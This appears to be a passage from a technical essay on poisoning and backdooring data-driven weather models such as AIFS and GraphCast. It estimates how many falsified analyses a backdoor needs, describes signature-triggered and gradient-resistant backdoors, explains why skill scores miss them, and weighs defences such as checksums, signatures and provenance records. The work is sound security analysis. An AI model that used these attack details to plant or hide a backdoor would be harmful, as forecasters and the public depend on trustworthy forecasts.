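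The attacker changes each part of the forecast by up to 30% and calculates how much the cost of running the grid rises, to find the hours when errors are most costly. The attacker then searches past records for real sequences that would be especially costly if the operator expected them at the wrong time, adjusts them slightly to increase the damage, and uses them as the false pattern. These sequences look plausible because they come from real records.

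In one comparison, GridTroj did more damage than BACKTIME even though its false forecasts had smaller errors. Forecast error is therefore a poor measure of how much damage an attack does. Someone poisoning weather data for financial gain might also prefer a small error in the wind forecast for a region full of turbines to a large false storm, and the small error would be harder to notice.

Chen and colleagues also describe an earlier attack on energy forecasts that poisoned a linear regression model to raise operating costs by altering half of the training examples at random. An attacker is unlikely to control that much of a weather archive. But a linear model has little capacity to learn a rare exception, so this figure is a poor guide to how much data an attacker would have to alter to poison a large neural network.

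### How many false examples an attacker needs

Backdoor attacks on neural forecasting models have worked with a much smaller share of the training data poisoned. BACKTIME usually poisons 3% of the time steps, but it also worked on traffic data at 1.5%. Xiang and colleagues succeeded by poisoning 1% of the training examples.

The 3% counts only the time steps at which the attacker begins a false pattern, so it is lower than the share of altered data. Each trigger and its pattern together overwrite 11 steps. If these 11-step stretches do not overlap, a third of all time steps contain false values. The attacker alters only 30% of the variables, so about a tenth of all values in the dataset are false.

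For the ERA5 years used to train AIFS, 3% of the starting times would be about 1,900 and 1% about 640. The fine-tuning period contains only about 10,000 analyses, so 1% would be roughly 100. These figures assume that the required share stays the same for a much larger model and dataset, which the experiments do not test.

The success of an attack may depend on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the training data. With language models, as mentioned earlier, the number needed hardly depended on the amount of clean data. That result is not evidence about weather models, but if the same were true of them and 100 false examples were enough, those examples would make up 0.16% of the ERA5 starting times, and a longer archive would give no extra protection.

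Weather models could well need more poisoned examples than language models, because a weather trigger has to stand out from the natural variation of the atmosphere, while a language model's trigger can be a string that occurs nowhere else in the training text. The false weather may also occupy only a small part of the map. On a 0.25° grid, a storm 5° across covers about 400 of a million points, so it contributes little to the loss unless its errors are very large. Xiang and colleagues solved a similar problem by giving the poisoned part of the loss more weight, but an attacker who can only alter the archive cannot do that.

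Researchers could measure how many false storms a backdoor needs by using a small global model on a coarse grid. They would plant 10, 100 or 1,000 false storms in copies of ERA5, train on 5, 20 and 44 years of data, and record which of the trained models have a working backdoor. If 100 storms were enough for all three record lengths, the size of the archive would not protect it. If the number needed grew in proportion to the length of the record, an attacker would have to falsify many more states to poison the full archive, and would be easier to catch.

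## Historical archives and retraining

To poison a global weather model with a hundred false storms, an attacker would have to add them to its training data. Mahendran and colleagues consider this impractical because it requires access to the data, affects only models trained later, and would be easy to detect in a well-documented historical record such as ERA5.

The argument works well against someone who breaks into a computer and edits old ERA5 files, but less well for the recent operational analyses that centres use for fine-tuning. Someone who falsifies a satellite's measurements today needs no access to the archive, because the centre itself assimilates the measurements and stores the resulting analysis.

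### How ECMWF makes and corrects ERA5

ECMWF produces ERA5 with a version of its physics-based system that it used for daily forecasts in 2016. The archive begins in January 1940 and describes the atmosphere every hour on a 31 km grid. ECMWF processes atmospheric observations with 4D-Var, but it gets sea-surface temperature and sea ice from outside suppliers as finished maps. Hersbach, Bell and colleagues explain in *ERA6 reanalysis is in production* that this limited ECMWF's ability to check the maps' quality.

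According to the Climate Data Guide's *ERA5 atmospheric reanalysis*, ECMWF adds one day of data to the archive every day, five days behind real time, and can still change the data for three months if it finds a serious problem. ECMWF calls this preliminary release ERA5T, and the final release replaces it.

ECMWF has had to make such a correction at least twice. In December 2021, ECMWF (2021) warned users that its monitoring had found abnormal snow depths from Central Asian stations in the data from September onwards. It withdrew the readings and reran the reanalysis for those months. In 2024 it did the same for July to October because of unrepresentative snow readings from the Alps. EMD's *Important* (2024), a notice from a wind energy software company, describes this as the second time since late 2019 that the final data differed from the preliminary data.

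In both cases, faulty readings passed quality control and entered the archive, though neither was an attack. ECMWF notified users roughly three months after the date of the first affected data, about when preliminary data become final. Falsified readings designed to look ordinary could easily take longer to find.

The corrections also changed winds far from the snow. Ahsbahs, Thøgersen and Sørensen (2021) of EMD compared winds 100 metres above the ground before and after the first correction. Monthly averages differed by about 0.1 m/s, with the largest differences in the tropics, but winds at single times differed by as much as 10 to 15 m/s. For the second correction, EMD (2024) found differences of up to 10 m/s at single times. Snow in Central Asia probably has little direct influence on tropical winds. The butterfly effect is a more likely explanation, because any change to the run lets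 thunderstorms develop differently. Comparing a corrected reanalysis with the original therefore shows differences in many places, and may not be enough to identify the reading that caused them.

Some errors surface only after the three months are over. ERA5's lower stratosphere was much too cold from 2000 to 2006 because ECMWF had specified unsuitable background errors for those years. ECMWF made a new set of analyses for the period, ERA5.1, as described in *ERA5.1* from GDEX, a data archive of the US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR). Stepaniak (2020), in *ERA5.1*, did not expect ECMWF to offer them through its public data store and announced that NCAR was producing its own copy. The German Climate Computing Centre (DKRZ) lists ERA5, ERA5T and ERA5.1 as separate products in *ECMWF Reanalysis Products*.

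ERA5 has two versions of the years 2000 to 2006, one colder than the other, and anyone who trains a model on it has to choose between them. The model card for ECMWF's current AIFS ensemble, *AIFS ENS v2*, specifies ERA5 for 1979 to 2022 but not which version of 2000 to 2006. Training on the colder version would not be a security problem, but checking the training data requires a record of exactly which data were used, and the archive's name and a range of years are not enough to identify them.

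ECMWF also published, and later replaced, a preliminary version of the data for years before 1979. According to ECMWF's documentation, the tropical cyclones in that version were too intense. ECMWF found this systematic error in its own archive, which supports Mahendran and colleagues, but a few wrong storms among many correct ones would be harder to find.

ECMWF has begun producing ERA6, the successor to ERA5, in parallel ten-year streams, and expects to publish the first data, covering 2007 onwards, towards the end of 2027. ERA6 will use satellite data from the late 1960s onwards that ECMWF and its partners have rescued or reprocessed, as well as station records from institutions that have opened their archives. An attacker could try to falsify one of these old records before ECMWF assimilates it. When centres first train on ERA6, few outside users will have had a chance to notice anything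 odd in it.

### What a comparison of files can reveal

The simplest way to detect a changed file is with a checksum, a short number computed from the file's contents. With a modern method such as SHA-256, changing one temperature produces a completely different checksum, and nobody knows how to make a second file with the same checksum. An attacker who can replace a file on a server can often replace the checksum beside it, so a digital signature is useful because it confirms who issued the checksum.

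Checksums can only verify exact copies, and training data are rarely exact copies of the original archive. For example, NCAR put ERA5.1 on a different grid and saved it in two file formats, and ECMWF interpolates its operational analyses before training AIFS on them. Any conversion changes the checksum, whether or not someone has tampered with the data, so the centre has to issue a new checksum after every conversion, and somebody has to verify the conversion itself.

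A centre can do this by repeating the conversion for a random sample of states and comparing the numbers. If an attacker has altered 120 of the roughly 64,000 ERA5 states used for AIFS, a sample of 1,000 contains at least one altered state with probability

$$1-\left(1-\frac{120}{64{,}000}\right)^{1000}\approx 85\%.$$

With 2,500 states, the probability is about 99%. This would take the centre far less computing power than training. So Mahendran and colleagues are right that altered ERA5 files are easy to detect, provided someone compares them with a reliable original.

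Copies of archives can contain errors even without an attacker. In 2022, ECMWF reported in the documentation of its climate bulletin data that an incomplete retrieval of ERA5 during a move of its data storage had affected relative humidity. Many organisations train on copies held by others. Christopher Subich of Environment and Climate Change Canada, for instance, took most of the ERA5 data for one experiment from WeatherBench 2, a public collection for testing data-driven models. If someone altered such a collection, every model trained on it could learn the same false weather, and two users who compared their downloads would find no difference.

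Checksums and comparisons between copies cannot detect a false observation that entered the reanalysis before ECMWF wrote the file, because every copy contains the resulting error and the signature is valid. ECMWF has three months to notice such an error in ERA5, but a centre makes its operational analyses for that day's forecasts and does not normally correct them later.

### What the models learned from, and when

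GraphCast, GenCast and AIFS were all first trained on ERA5. Google DeepMind trained GenCast on ERA5 data for 1979 to 2018 and, according to *MAUSAM* (2025), fine-tuned GraphCast on ECMWF's operational data for 2016 to 2021. Subich then adapted a version of GraphCast to Canada's own analyses (*Efficient fine-tuning of 37-level GraphCast with the Canadian global deterministic analysis*, 2024). He could use only analyses from July 2019 to December 2021, because Canada upgraded its physics-based system at the start and end of that period.

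ECMWF fine-tuned the first versions of AIFS on even less operational data. Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues (2026) report in *AIFS Single 1.1.0* that the experimental version 0.2.1 used only 2019 and 2020, and version 1.0 used 2016 to 2022. When they retrained version 1.1.0 with the shorter record, most of its gain in the upper atmosphere disappeared. They conclude that frequent model updates are important.

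The computing needed for training is also unlikely to keep updates as rare as they are now. ECMWF's full training run for the current ensemble took about a week on 32 graphics processors. Subich's fine-tuning took 37 processor-days, compared with about 2.5 processor-years for the original training of GraphCast, though on different hardware.

So far, however, no model in this group is retrained continuously. GenCast's developers trained it once. ECMWF retrains AIFS for a new version, and it timed version 2 to coincide with an upgrade of the physics-based system. It has released AIFS Single three times, in February 2025, in August 2025 to correct a fault in its rain forecasts, and in May 2026.

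Mahendran and colleagues are right that a model's training data are already old when it goes into operation. Version 1.0 of AIFS Single went into operation 26 months after its training data ended, and version 2 of the ensemble 16 months after. If the next versions keep to the shorter delay, an observation falsified in October 2026 could not affect an operational AIFS through training until early 2028.

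But an analysis can stay in use for a long time. AIFS 0.2.1, AIFS Single 1.0, version 2 of the ensemble and the operational version of GraphCast were all trained on ECMWF's operational analyses of 2019. NOAA then fine-tuned that version of GraphCast for an experimental system. A false storm in those analyses could have influenced the first four models directly and NOAA's through the parameters it inherited from GraphCast. Replacing a model doesn't remove the false data if its successor was trained on the same year.

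### How much thirty days of false data would count

An attacker who falsifies every six-hourly analysis for thirty days alters 120 states. Those states make up 0.2% of a 40-year archive (58,400 states) but 4.1% of a two-year fine-tuning set (2,920 states).

The table repeats this calculation for real fine-tuning periods, assuming four states a day. The AIFS ENS row excludes the additional experimental analyses from 2024. The dates for NOAA's experimental system come from *NOAA GraphCast Global Forecast System (GFS)* in the Registry of Open Data on AWS.

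| Model | Fine-tuning period | States | Share of 120 false states |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIFS 0.2.1, experimental | 2019–2020 | 2,924 | 4.1% |
| AIFS Single 1.0 | 2016–2022 | 10,228 | 1.2% |
| AIFS ENS version 2 | 2018–2024 | 10,228 | 1.2% |
| GraphCast, operational version | 2016–2021 | 8,768 | 1.4% |
| GraphCast adapted to Canadian analyses | July 2019 to December 2021 | 3,528 | 3.4% |
| NOAA's experimental GraphCast | March 2021 to September 2022 | 2,108 | 5.7% |

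NOAA's operational AIGFS is not in the table because NOAA's change log lists its data sources but not the years. Backdoors in smaller forecasting models worked when the attacker poisoned 1 to 3% of the examples or time steps. Judging by that percentage alone, a month of tampering could be enough for any model in the table.

The comparison overstates the attacker's influence, though. A false state accounts for a larger share of the changes made in fine-tuning, but those changes are much smaller than the ones made in the first phase of training. For AIFS Single 1.0, the peak learning rate, which scales every change to the parameters, was 39 times lower in fine-tuning. Training also used each fine-tuning state only about 12 times, compared with about 65 times for each ERA5 state.

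The GraphCast version that Subich adapted has about 37 million parameters, while a single forecast state contains about 235 million values, so the model cannot memorise even one training example at full precision. Subich therefore expects it to resist overfitting, even on small datasets. His argument also makes it unlikely that GraphCast would reproduce an isolated false state in detail. A backdoor needs much less memory, however, because the model only has to learn one association between a trigger and a type of weather.

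The falsified share of all states can also understate an attack's effect. A model learns how hurricanes behave mainly from hurricanes, so calm days do little to dilute the effect of a false hurricane. If a certain kind of hurricane occurs five times a year, one false example is 10% of the examples in two years of data and 0.5% of those in 40 years. An attacker who targets a rare kind of weather may therefore need to falsify only a few days.

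ECMWF's work on AIFS version 2 shows that a short stretch of data can noticeably change a model. ECMWF had only about five months of prototype analyses from its new physics-based system. In *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*, Chantry, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that fine-tuning on these analyses alone, as a last step, either overfitted or failed to teach the model the new behaviour, depending on the learning rate. Mixing them with the older operational analyses worked better.

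The five months of data improved forecasts that started from the new analyses. But December was the only Arctic winter month among them, and temperature errors near the Arctic surface were up to 30% larger than those of the old model with the old analyses. Chantry and colleagues expect more data, covering more of the year, to help. The model apparently learned about Arctic winters in the new system from very few weeks of data. This does not test poisoning, because the new behaviour was present in every prototype state, whereas an attacker would probably falsify only some of them.

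Mixing also dilutes tampered data. The prototype data covered about 170 days, or 680 states, so thirty false days would have made up 18% of a final training stage that used only that data. They would make up about 1% of the mixture. ECMWF chose the mixture to improve forecast skill, and the protection was a side benefit.

### What a false observation leaves behind

A false observation can distort the current forecast and also leave an error in the analysis that a later model learns from. A single false reading has a tiny effect on that later model. In the earlier example, a thermometer that reads 3 °C too high beside four correct ones shifts the analysis by 0.43 °C at one grid point, which changes one value among millions in one of about 10,000 states.

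A constant falsification does little more, even from a satellite with wide coverage, because it shifts the training inputs and targets together. To teach the model something false, the attacker needs a recurring pattern, such as a trigger in one analysis followed by false weather in the next, and both parts have to survive data assimilation.

NOAA's experimental GraphCast is an exception because its training inputs and targets came from different archives. NOAA used its own GDAS analyses as the starting states and ERA5 as the targets. A constant error found only in ERA5 therefore affects the targets but not the inputs, so an attacker could use it to create a steady bias. If false readings made ERA5 1 °C too warm over a region for thirty of the 527 days, and nothing in the inputs distinguished those days from the others, the model's forecasts there would become about 0.06 °C too warm. By contrast,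 an error found only in GDAS pairs false starting states with correct targets, so the model can learn to compensate. AIGFS also combines GDAS inputs with targets from several sources, including ERA5.

None of the poisoning experiments covered so far tests whether the remains of a false observation affect a later model. Researchers could test this without staging an attack by using ECMWF's snow corrections. Anyone who kept the preliminary data for September to December 2021 could fine-tune one model on them and another on the corrected data, then compare temperature forecasts for Central Asia. They would need to train each model several times, because two runs on identical data also differ slightly. If even these errors, which were large enough for ECMWF to notice, had no measurable effect, smaller falsifications would be unlikely to matter unless someone had designed them to influence training.

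### Corrections that learn every day

The exception that Mahendran and colleagues make for continuous retraining fits a much simpler kind of model. Weather services and companies often correct a global forecast for a particular place, such as an airport or a wind farm, by comparing recent forecasts with the readings of a local station. A simple scheme updates the correction $b$ every day:

$$b_k=(1-\alpha)\,b_{k-1}+\alpha\,e_k,$$

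where $e_k$ is the latest reading minus the forecast for it, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the scheme adapts.

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.1, the forecasts are perfect, and someone makes the station read 3 °C too high for five days. The correction then reaches

$$3\,(1-0.9^5)\approx1.2\ \text{°C},$$

so the next forecast for that place is 1.2 °C too warm. A week after the false readings stop, it is still 0.6 °C too warm. The attacker waits days instead of years and needs no knowledge of the global model. There may also be no neighbouring stations to outweigh the false one, as there are in data assimilation. A single daily maximum that is 4 °C too high, similar to the suspicious one at Charles de Gaulle airport, would shift the next forecast by 0.4 °C.

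The damage is limited to one place and usually one variable, so this attack could not fabricate a hurricane, but it might be enough to influence a bet on tomorrow's temperature or the price of a wind farm's output. Using the median error of the past thirty days would be more robust, because five false days can barely change it, but the model would adapt more slowly when the season changes. None of the three objections raised by Mahendran and colleagues applies to such a model, because the attacker writes to the training data through the sensor, the effect appears the next day, and the data are too recent for anyone to have studied them.

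### Protecting the data

A provenance record lists where each part of a dataset came from and what people have done to it since. For a weather model, it would identify every training state, its version, the software that converted it and its checksum. ECMWF already keeps some of this information. For example, a public ECMWF log shows that one channel of a Metop-C satellite instrument was excluded from 15 January 2026 because of increasing noise. If investigators discovered years later that a satellite had sent false data, they could use a complete provenance record to find which analyses had used that data.

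ECMWF describes the development of its AIFS models with its Anemoi software as reproducible and traceable, but outsiders cannot repeat all of it because, according to the AIFS ENS model card, the prototype analyses used for fine-tuning are not available to users. Although these analyses are a small part of the training data, outsiders cannot compare them with another copy the way ERA5 users can. ECMWF could publish checksums of the analyses without releasing the data, which would at least make it possible to detect later changes.

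Signatures are most useful when the producer adds them as it writes the data. ECMWF could sign each month of ERA6 as the production streams finish it, and users could then check any copy, whoever hosts it. Signing a dataset is separate from signing a model's parameters, and neither shows that the contents are correct.

A centre should also store a copy of every training set where nobody can overwrite it. Without that copy, it might not know what data an old model had learned from. If the centre later finds a month of false data, it can remove that month and retrain the model. This is realistic because training a complete AIFS ensemble takes about a week of computing, though testing the new model would take longer.

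A centre can look for false observations in the archive by comparing it with an independent reanalysis, such as NASA's MERRA-2 or Japan's JRA-3Q. These use different physics-based models but many of the same satellites, so falsified data from one satellite could affect all of them. Reanalyses also disagree without any tampering. For the storm Egon near Dieppe in January 2017, Hersbach and colleagues report a maximum gust of 32.7 m/s in ERA5 and 38.7 m/s in ERA6, compared with a measured maximum of 40.6 m/s. An attacker could therefore change a storm's gusts by several metres per second without exceeding the ordinary difference between two archives.

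Averaging over time makes the comparison more sensitive. Suppose two reanalyses typically differ by 1 °C at some place, and an attacker warms one of them by 0.3 °C for thirty days. If the differences in the 120 six-hourly states were all independent, their average would vary by only 0.09 °C, and the false warming would stand out. But weather persists, so perhaps only one state a day is independent. The average would then vary by 0.18 °C, and 0.3 °C would no longer be clearly unusual. Comparison with another reanalysis is therefore better at finding long, constant falsifications than the short patterns that a backdoor would need.

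### Testing the new model before release

Testing the trained model is a centre's last chance to find poisoned data. According to slides published by the climate research project GEWEX (2026), ECMWF first trains candidate models on a grid of about one degree, then retrains the most promising ones at about 30 km and validates these more rigorously before choosing one. For AIFS version 2, it also gave users test forecasts before the release and published scorecards, which compare the new model's errors with the old one's by region, variable and lead time.

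Like routine performance scores, these tests can miss rare failures. The scorecards for version 2 of the ensemble cover January to March 2026, outside the Atlantic hurricane season, so they don't measure how well the model forecasts Atlantic hurricanes. Even a full year might include only a few of the storms an attacker targeted, and a scorecard averages forecasts of those storms with all the others.

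A forecast's score also depends on the reference data it is compared with. In one comparison, Chantry and colleagues used the analysis from which each forecast started as the truth. If a falsified instrument still influences that analysis, a model that has learned the false pattern scores better for reproducing it. Comparing forecasts with independent station and balloon measurements avoids this, as long as the falsified instrument is not among them. ECMWF compares forecasts with both analyses and measurements.

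ECMWF had good reasons to release version 2 despite the larger Arctic errors. It knew the likely cause, the errors were less evident when forecasts were compared with observations, and the old model did worse with the new analyses. An equally plausible explanation could lead a forecasting centre to accept a bias introduced by an attacker, particularly when the physics-based system changes at the same time.

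A more specific test would be to fine-tune a second model without a suspicious month and see which forecasts change. Moldovan and colleagues similarly retrained AIFS on fewer years of data to measure the value of the additional years. A centre could run both models on a few hundred past hurricanes and look for storms where their forecasts differ. This would show whether the suspicious month had taught the model something false about a type of hurricane, but it could miss a backdoor, because the past storms would not contain the trigger. The centre would also need a reason to suspect a particular month, or enough computing time to leave out each month in turn, which for seven years of data means 84 rounds of fine-tuning.

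## Altering the model's parameters

An attacker with access to the finished model can attack it without touching its training data, by replacing the parameter file, fine-tuning the model towards a false response, or tampering with the program that trains or runs it. Mahendran and colleagues consider model poisoning possible, but less of a risk in weather forecasting than in other fields, and less of a risk than data poisoning or evasion. They give no reason in the one sentence they devote to it, but they say elsewhere that supply chains are not currently a problem for weather forecasting, although they are for generative AI.

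### From a developer's release to a daily forecast

Weather models have short supply chains. NOAA, for example, built AIGFS on GraphCast. A national weather service could build on AIFS in the same way, because ECMWF lets anyone download, run, fine-tune and redistribute every operational version. The table shows the path of such a model from its developer to the service's daily forecast.

| Stage | Who could change the model | What could reveal the change |
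|---|---|---|
| The developer trains the model and saves the file | Staff or intruders with access to the training program or the file | Retraining, or comparison with an earlier copy |
| The developer uploads the file to a public repository | Anyone who controls the developer's account or the repository | The developer's signature, or a checksum published elsewhere |
| The service downloads a copy | Whoever hosts the copy | The same signature or checksum |
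| The service fine-tunes the model on its own analyses | Staff or intruders with access to the training program or its settings | Repeating the fine-tuning from a verified file |
| The service installs and runs the model | Staff or intruders with access to the operational computers | Comparison of the installed files with the approved ones |

Tampering is especially hard to detect after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, a single altered parameter shows that something is wrong with the file. Fine-tuning legitimately changes parameters throughout the model and leaves the service with a file that nobody else has, so it can't be checked against another copy.

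Fine-tuning a model to cause harm takes no more equipment than fine-tuning it for legitimate use. Google DeepMind published GraphCast's parameters and the program that runs it, but not the training program. Subich wrote a replacement and fine-tuned the model on four graphics processors, so withholding the training program makes an attack more work but does not prevent it. ECMWF's training software is already public. In *First AIFS model weights are now open*, ECMWF said it also planned to release the optimiser states, the running values that training uses to set its step sizes, so that users could fine-tune AIFS more easily.

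A tampered program can change the forecasts even if the parameters stay intact. Software rescales each variable before it enters the network, and one wrong constant there could make every temperature slightly too high. ECMWF's *aifs-single* lists preprocessing components as well as parameters in an early AIFS file. Anemoi's *checkpoint* documents a function that checks whether the user's software matches the model file's requirements. By default, it checks only Anemoi's packages and only warns about differences. It seems designed to catch mismatched versions, so a tampered package with the right version number would probably pass.

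NOAA has since moved the demonstration version of AIGFS to Anemoi. It trained the new version on 45 years of ERA5 and fine-tuned it on four years of its own analyses, so it apparently no longer inherits Google DeepMind's parameters. But the new version shares software with AIFS, and if NOAA makes it operational, a tampered release of Anemoi could affect both NOAA and ECMWF.

### Why skill scores can miss the change

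Forecasting centres judge a new model mainly by its average error. The loss that Subich used, which follows GraphCast's original training, averages over the globe as

$$\sum_i \frac{a_i}{4\pi}\,(\hat{x}_i-x_i)^2,$$

where $a_i/4\pi$ is the share of the Earth's surface in grid cell $i$. It then combines these errors across variables, heights and lead times. Scorecards use similar averages over large regions and many dates.

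A false hurricane that fills a 5° by 5° square at 25° north covers 0.055% of the Earth. If the model's typical wind error is 2 m/s and its forecast wind is wrong by 30 m/s everywhere in the square, the global error of that forecast rises from 2 to 2.12 m/s. If the model makes four forecasts a day and this happens once in a year, the error for the whole year rises by about 0.004%, which is too small to notice.

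That calculation applies to a model that fails in a certain type of weather. A backdoor affects the scores even less, because the test dates do not contain its trigger. A centre that examines its worst forecasts one by one might catch the weather-dependent failure, but it would not find the backdoor.

### Backdoors that are provably hard to find

A centre could also search the model itself for a backdoor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that for some models no efficient search can succeed. In their example, a bank pays a company to train a model for loan decisions. The company delivers an accurate model, then sells loan applicants tiny changes that guarantee approval, such as different last digits in the loan amount.

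One construction works with any classifier. It uses a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The attacker adds a small verification circuit to the network. The circuit treats one part of the input as a message and another as its signature, and takes over the output if the signature is valid. Nobody without the key can find an input on which the altered model differs from the original, even with access to the parameters. The proof of this assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. However, someone who reads the parameters might recognise the added circuit, because the construction does not hide it.

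The takeover doesn't depend on the type of output, so it should also work in a model that produces weather maps. An attacker could easily fit a signature into the last digits of the millions of input values. But data assimilation and interpolation would scramble the last digits of a falsified observation, so the attacker would probably have to write the signature into the finished input on the centre's computers. Goldwasser and colleagues note that error-correcting codes can make the signature less fragile.

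A centre can exploit this fragility by randomly changing the last digits of the input and rerunning the model. Tiny random changes normally have little effect on the first days of a data-driven forecast, so if a storm vanishes from the new forecast, the centre has good reason to investigate. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a more general defence, which averages the output over noisy copies of the input and removes any backdoor whose trigger is much smaller than the noise. But their proof that the averaged model stays accurate requires the correct answer to vary smoothly with the input, which is doubtful for weather near the threshold of a severe storm. More noise also makes the model less accurate, and an attacker who knows the noise level can choose a larger trigger.

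Their other main construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has all the parameters and the training data. It applies to simple networks with one hidden layer, such as

$$h(x)=\operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_i w_i\cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot x+b_i)\big)\Big).$$

Training sets only the weights $w_i$, while the vectors $g_i$ are random and stay fixed. The attacker draws them so that, for a secret vector $k$, each $g_i\cdot k$ is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding $k$ to an input then shifts every cosine by half a period, which reverses its sign and therefore the model's decision. To distinguish these vectors from ordinary random ones, someone without $k$ would have to solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe are intractable.

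The attacker can use the prescribed training method and genuine data, and needs to tamper only with the random number generator. However, anyone who sees an input both with and without the trigger can learn $k$ by subtracting one from the other.

The proof that a backdoor can be hidden from an expert who has the model's file does not cover AIFS or GraphCast, because training adjusts all their layers. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor hidden in the random starting values could survive such training. Their theorem is still a good reason not to treat an unsuccessful search as proof that AIFS has no backdoor.

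Fine-tuning might remove a backdoor that nobody can find, as it did in one of the experiments on smaller forecasting models. However, Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that an attacker can convert any network into one of similar size that makes the same predictions and that gradient descent cannot change. The converted network is redundant enough that changing any single parameter doesn't affect its output. The gradient measures the effect of these single-parameter changes, so it is zero and training makes no progress. A weather service would notice that fine-tuning wasn't reducing the model's errors, so an attacker would want to protect only the backdoor and let the rest of the model adapt.

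Practical training includes a step that this theorem does not cover. Subich's optimiser also shrinks the parameters slightly in every round, regardless of the gradient. With his published settings, they shrink by at most about 3% over the course of fine-tuning. It is an open question whether that would disable a protected backdoor.

### Harmful code in model files

The security company ReversingLabs (2025) announced in February of that year that it had found two malicious models on Hugging Face, a public repository. The case involved harmful code, not false predictions. The code connected to a fixed internet address and could have given someone at that address control of the computer running it, according to *nullifAI*, a summary by the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF). Hugging Face removed the models within 24 hours of being told about them. ReversingLabs thought they looked more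 like a test of a new method than a serious attack.

The files used pickle, a Python format that stores instructions for rebuilding objects. These instructions can call other code, so loading a file can be dangerous. Hugging Face scans for suspicious instructions, but both files were malformed in a way its scanner could not handle, and it did not mark them as unsafe.

Such code attacks the computer that loads the file, regardless of what the model predicts. A backdoor in the parameters consists of ordinary numbers, so a malware scanner cannot detect it. An attacker could combine the two by using malicious code to get into a forecasting centre and then replacing the real parameters with backdoored ones.

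AIFS files also use a format that can contain code. Hugging Face marked both the early version and version 2 of AIFS Single as unsafe. This warns about what the files could do and is not evidence that they contain anything malicious. In *Unsafe Flagged Checkpoints*, the user geochrys asked for a copy in safetensors, a format that stores only numbers and descriptions of them. A maintainer replied that Anemoi could not yet load weights-only files, and gave no date for a change. In these cases, the genuine weather models carried a warning but the two malicious models did not. People who get used to ignoring the warning on genuine AIFS files may also ignore it on a tampered one.

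PyTorch, the machine-learning library Anemoi is built on, has loaded only weights by default since version 2.6. Users can turn this protection off, but according to the error message quoted in the forum post *UnpicklingError when loading a trained model*, they should do so only if they trust the file's source.

### Checking that a model is the right one

A safe file format keeps out harmful code but not harmful parameters. To guard against harmful parameters, a weather service has to confirm that it has the file the developer released. Hugging Face displays a SHA-256 checksum for files in ECMWF's AIFS repository. As with data archives, a signature would be safer if the developer keeps the signing key away from the account that holds the files. A signature would also let users verify copies on other sites.

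Users can skip checking a model file's hash without noticing. Anemoi's *Remote Checkpoints* explains how to run a model directly from Hugging Face by giving the organisation and model names. The example includes no hash, so anyone who follows it has to trust that nobody has replaced the file under that name. A weather service can instead download the file once, verify it and run the stored copy.

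Hashes and signatures can't reveal changes made to a model before the developer signed it. Another organisation could repeat the training and compare the results, but two untampered runs usually end with slightly different parameters, so a mismatch would not prove tampering. The organisation could instead use the model it retrained, since a full training run for the AIFS ensemble takes only about a week. It should generate its own random numbers for the training, because Goldwasser and colleagues showed that tampering with these can be enough to plant a backdoor. Outsiders retraining AIFS would still lack some of the data, because the analyses used for fine-tuning have not been released.

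### What publishing the parameters changes

Mahendran and colleagues describe a trade-off between transparency and security. Publishing a model's parameters helps an evasion attacker compute perturbations, but also makes the model harder to replace unnoticed, because anyone who has kept a copy can compare its hash with that of the file currently offered for download. ECMWF's page for the current AIFS ensemble showed about 1,700 downloads in a month.

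Outsiders can also check ECMWF's forecasts by rerunning AIFS Single on a suitable computer, because ECMWF publishes the starting conditions, parameters and forecasts. Rounding and different hardware will cause small differences, but a storm that appears in ECMWF's forecast and not in the rerun would suggest that the centre had used a different model or different starting conditions from the published ones. The comparison would not expose the attack if the published model contained a backdoor and the published starting conditions contained the trigger, because both runs would forecast the same false storm.

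The low rating that Mahendran and colleagues give this risk seems reasonable for ECMWF, because the centre trains its own models and outsiders can check both the files and the forecasts. The rating is less convincing for a weather service that fine-tunes a downloaded model and keeps the result private, because outsiders can't check either.

Model poisoning also seems no less of a risk than data poisoning. Mahendran and colleagues see the difficulty of access and the long delay as obstacles to data poisoning, but both matter less here. An attacker who alters the parameters needs access to a single file, 2.55 GB for the AIFS ensemble, and can test the altered model in advance. The change takes effect as soon as the centre runs that file.
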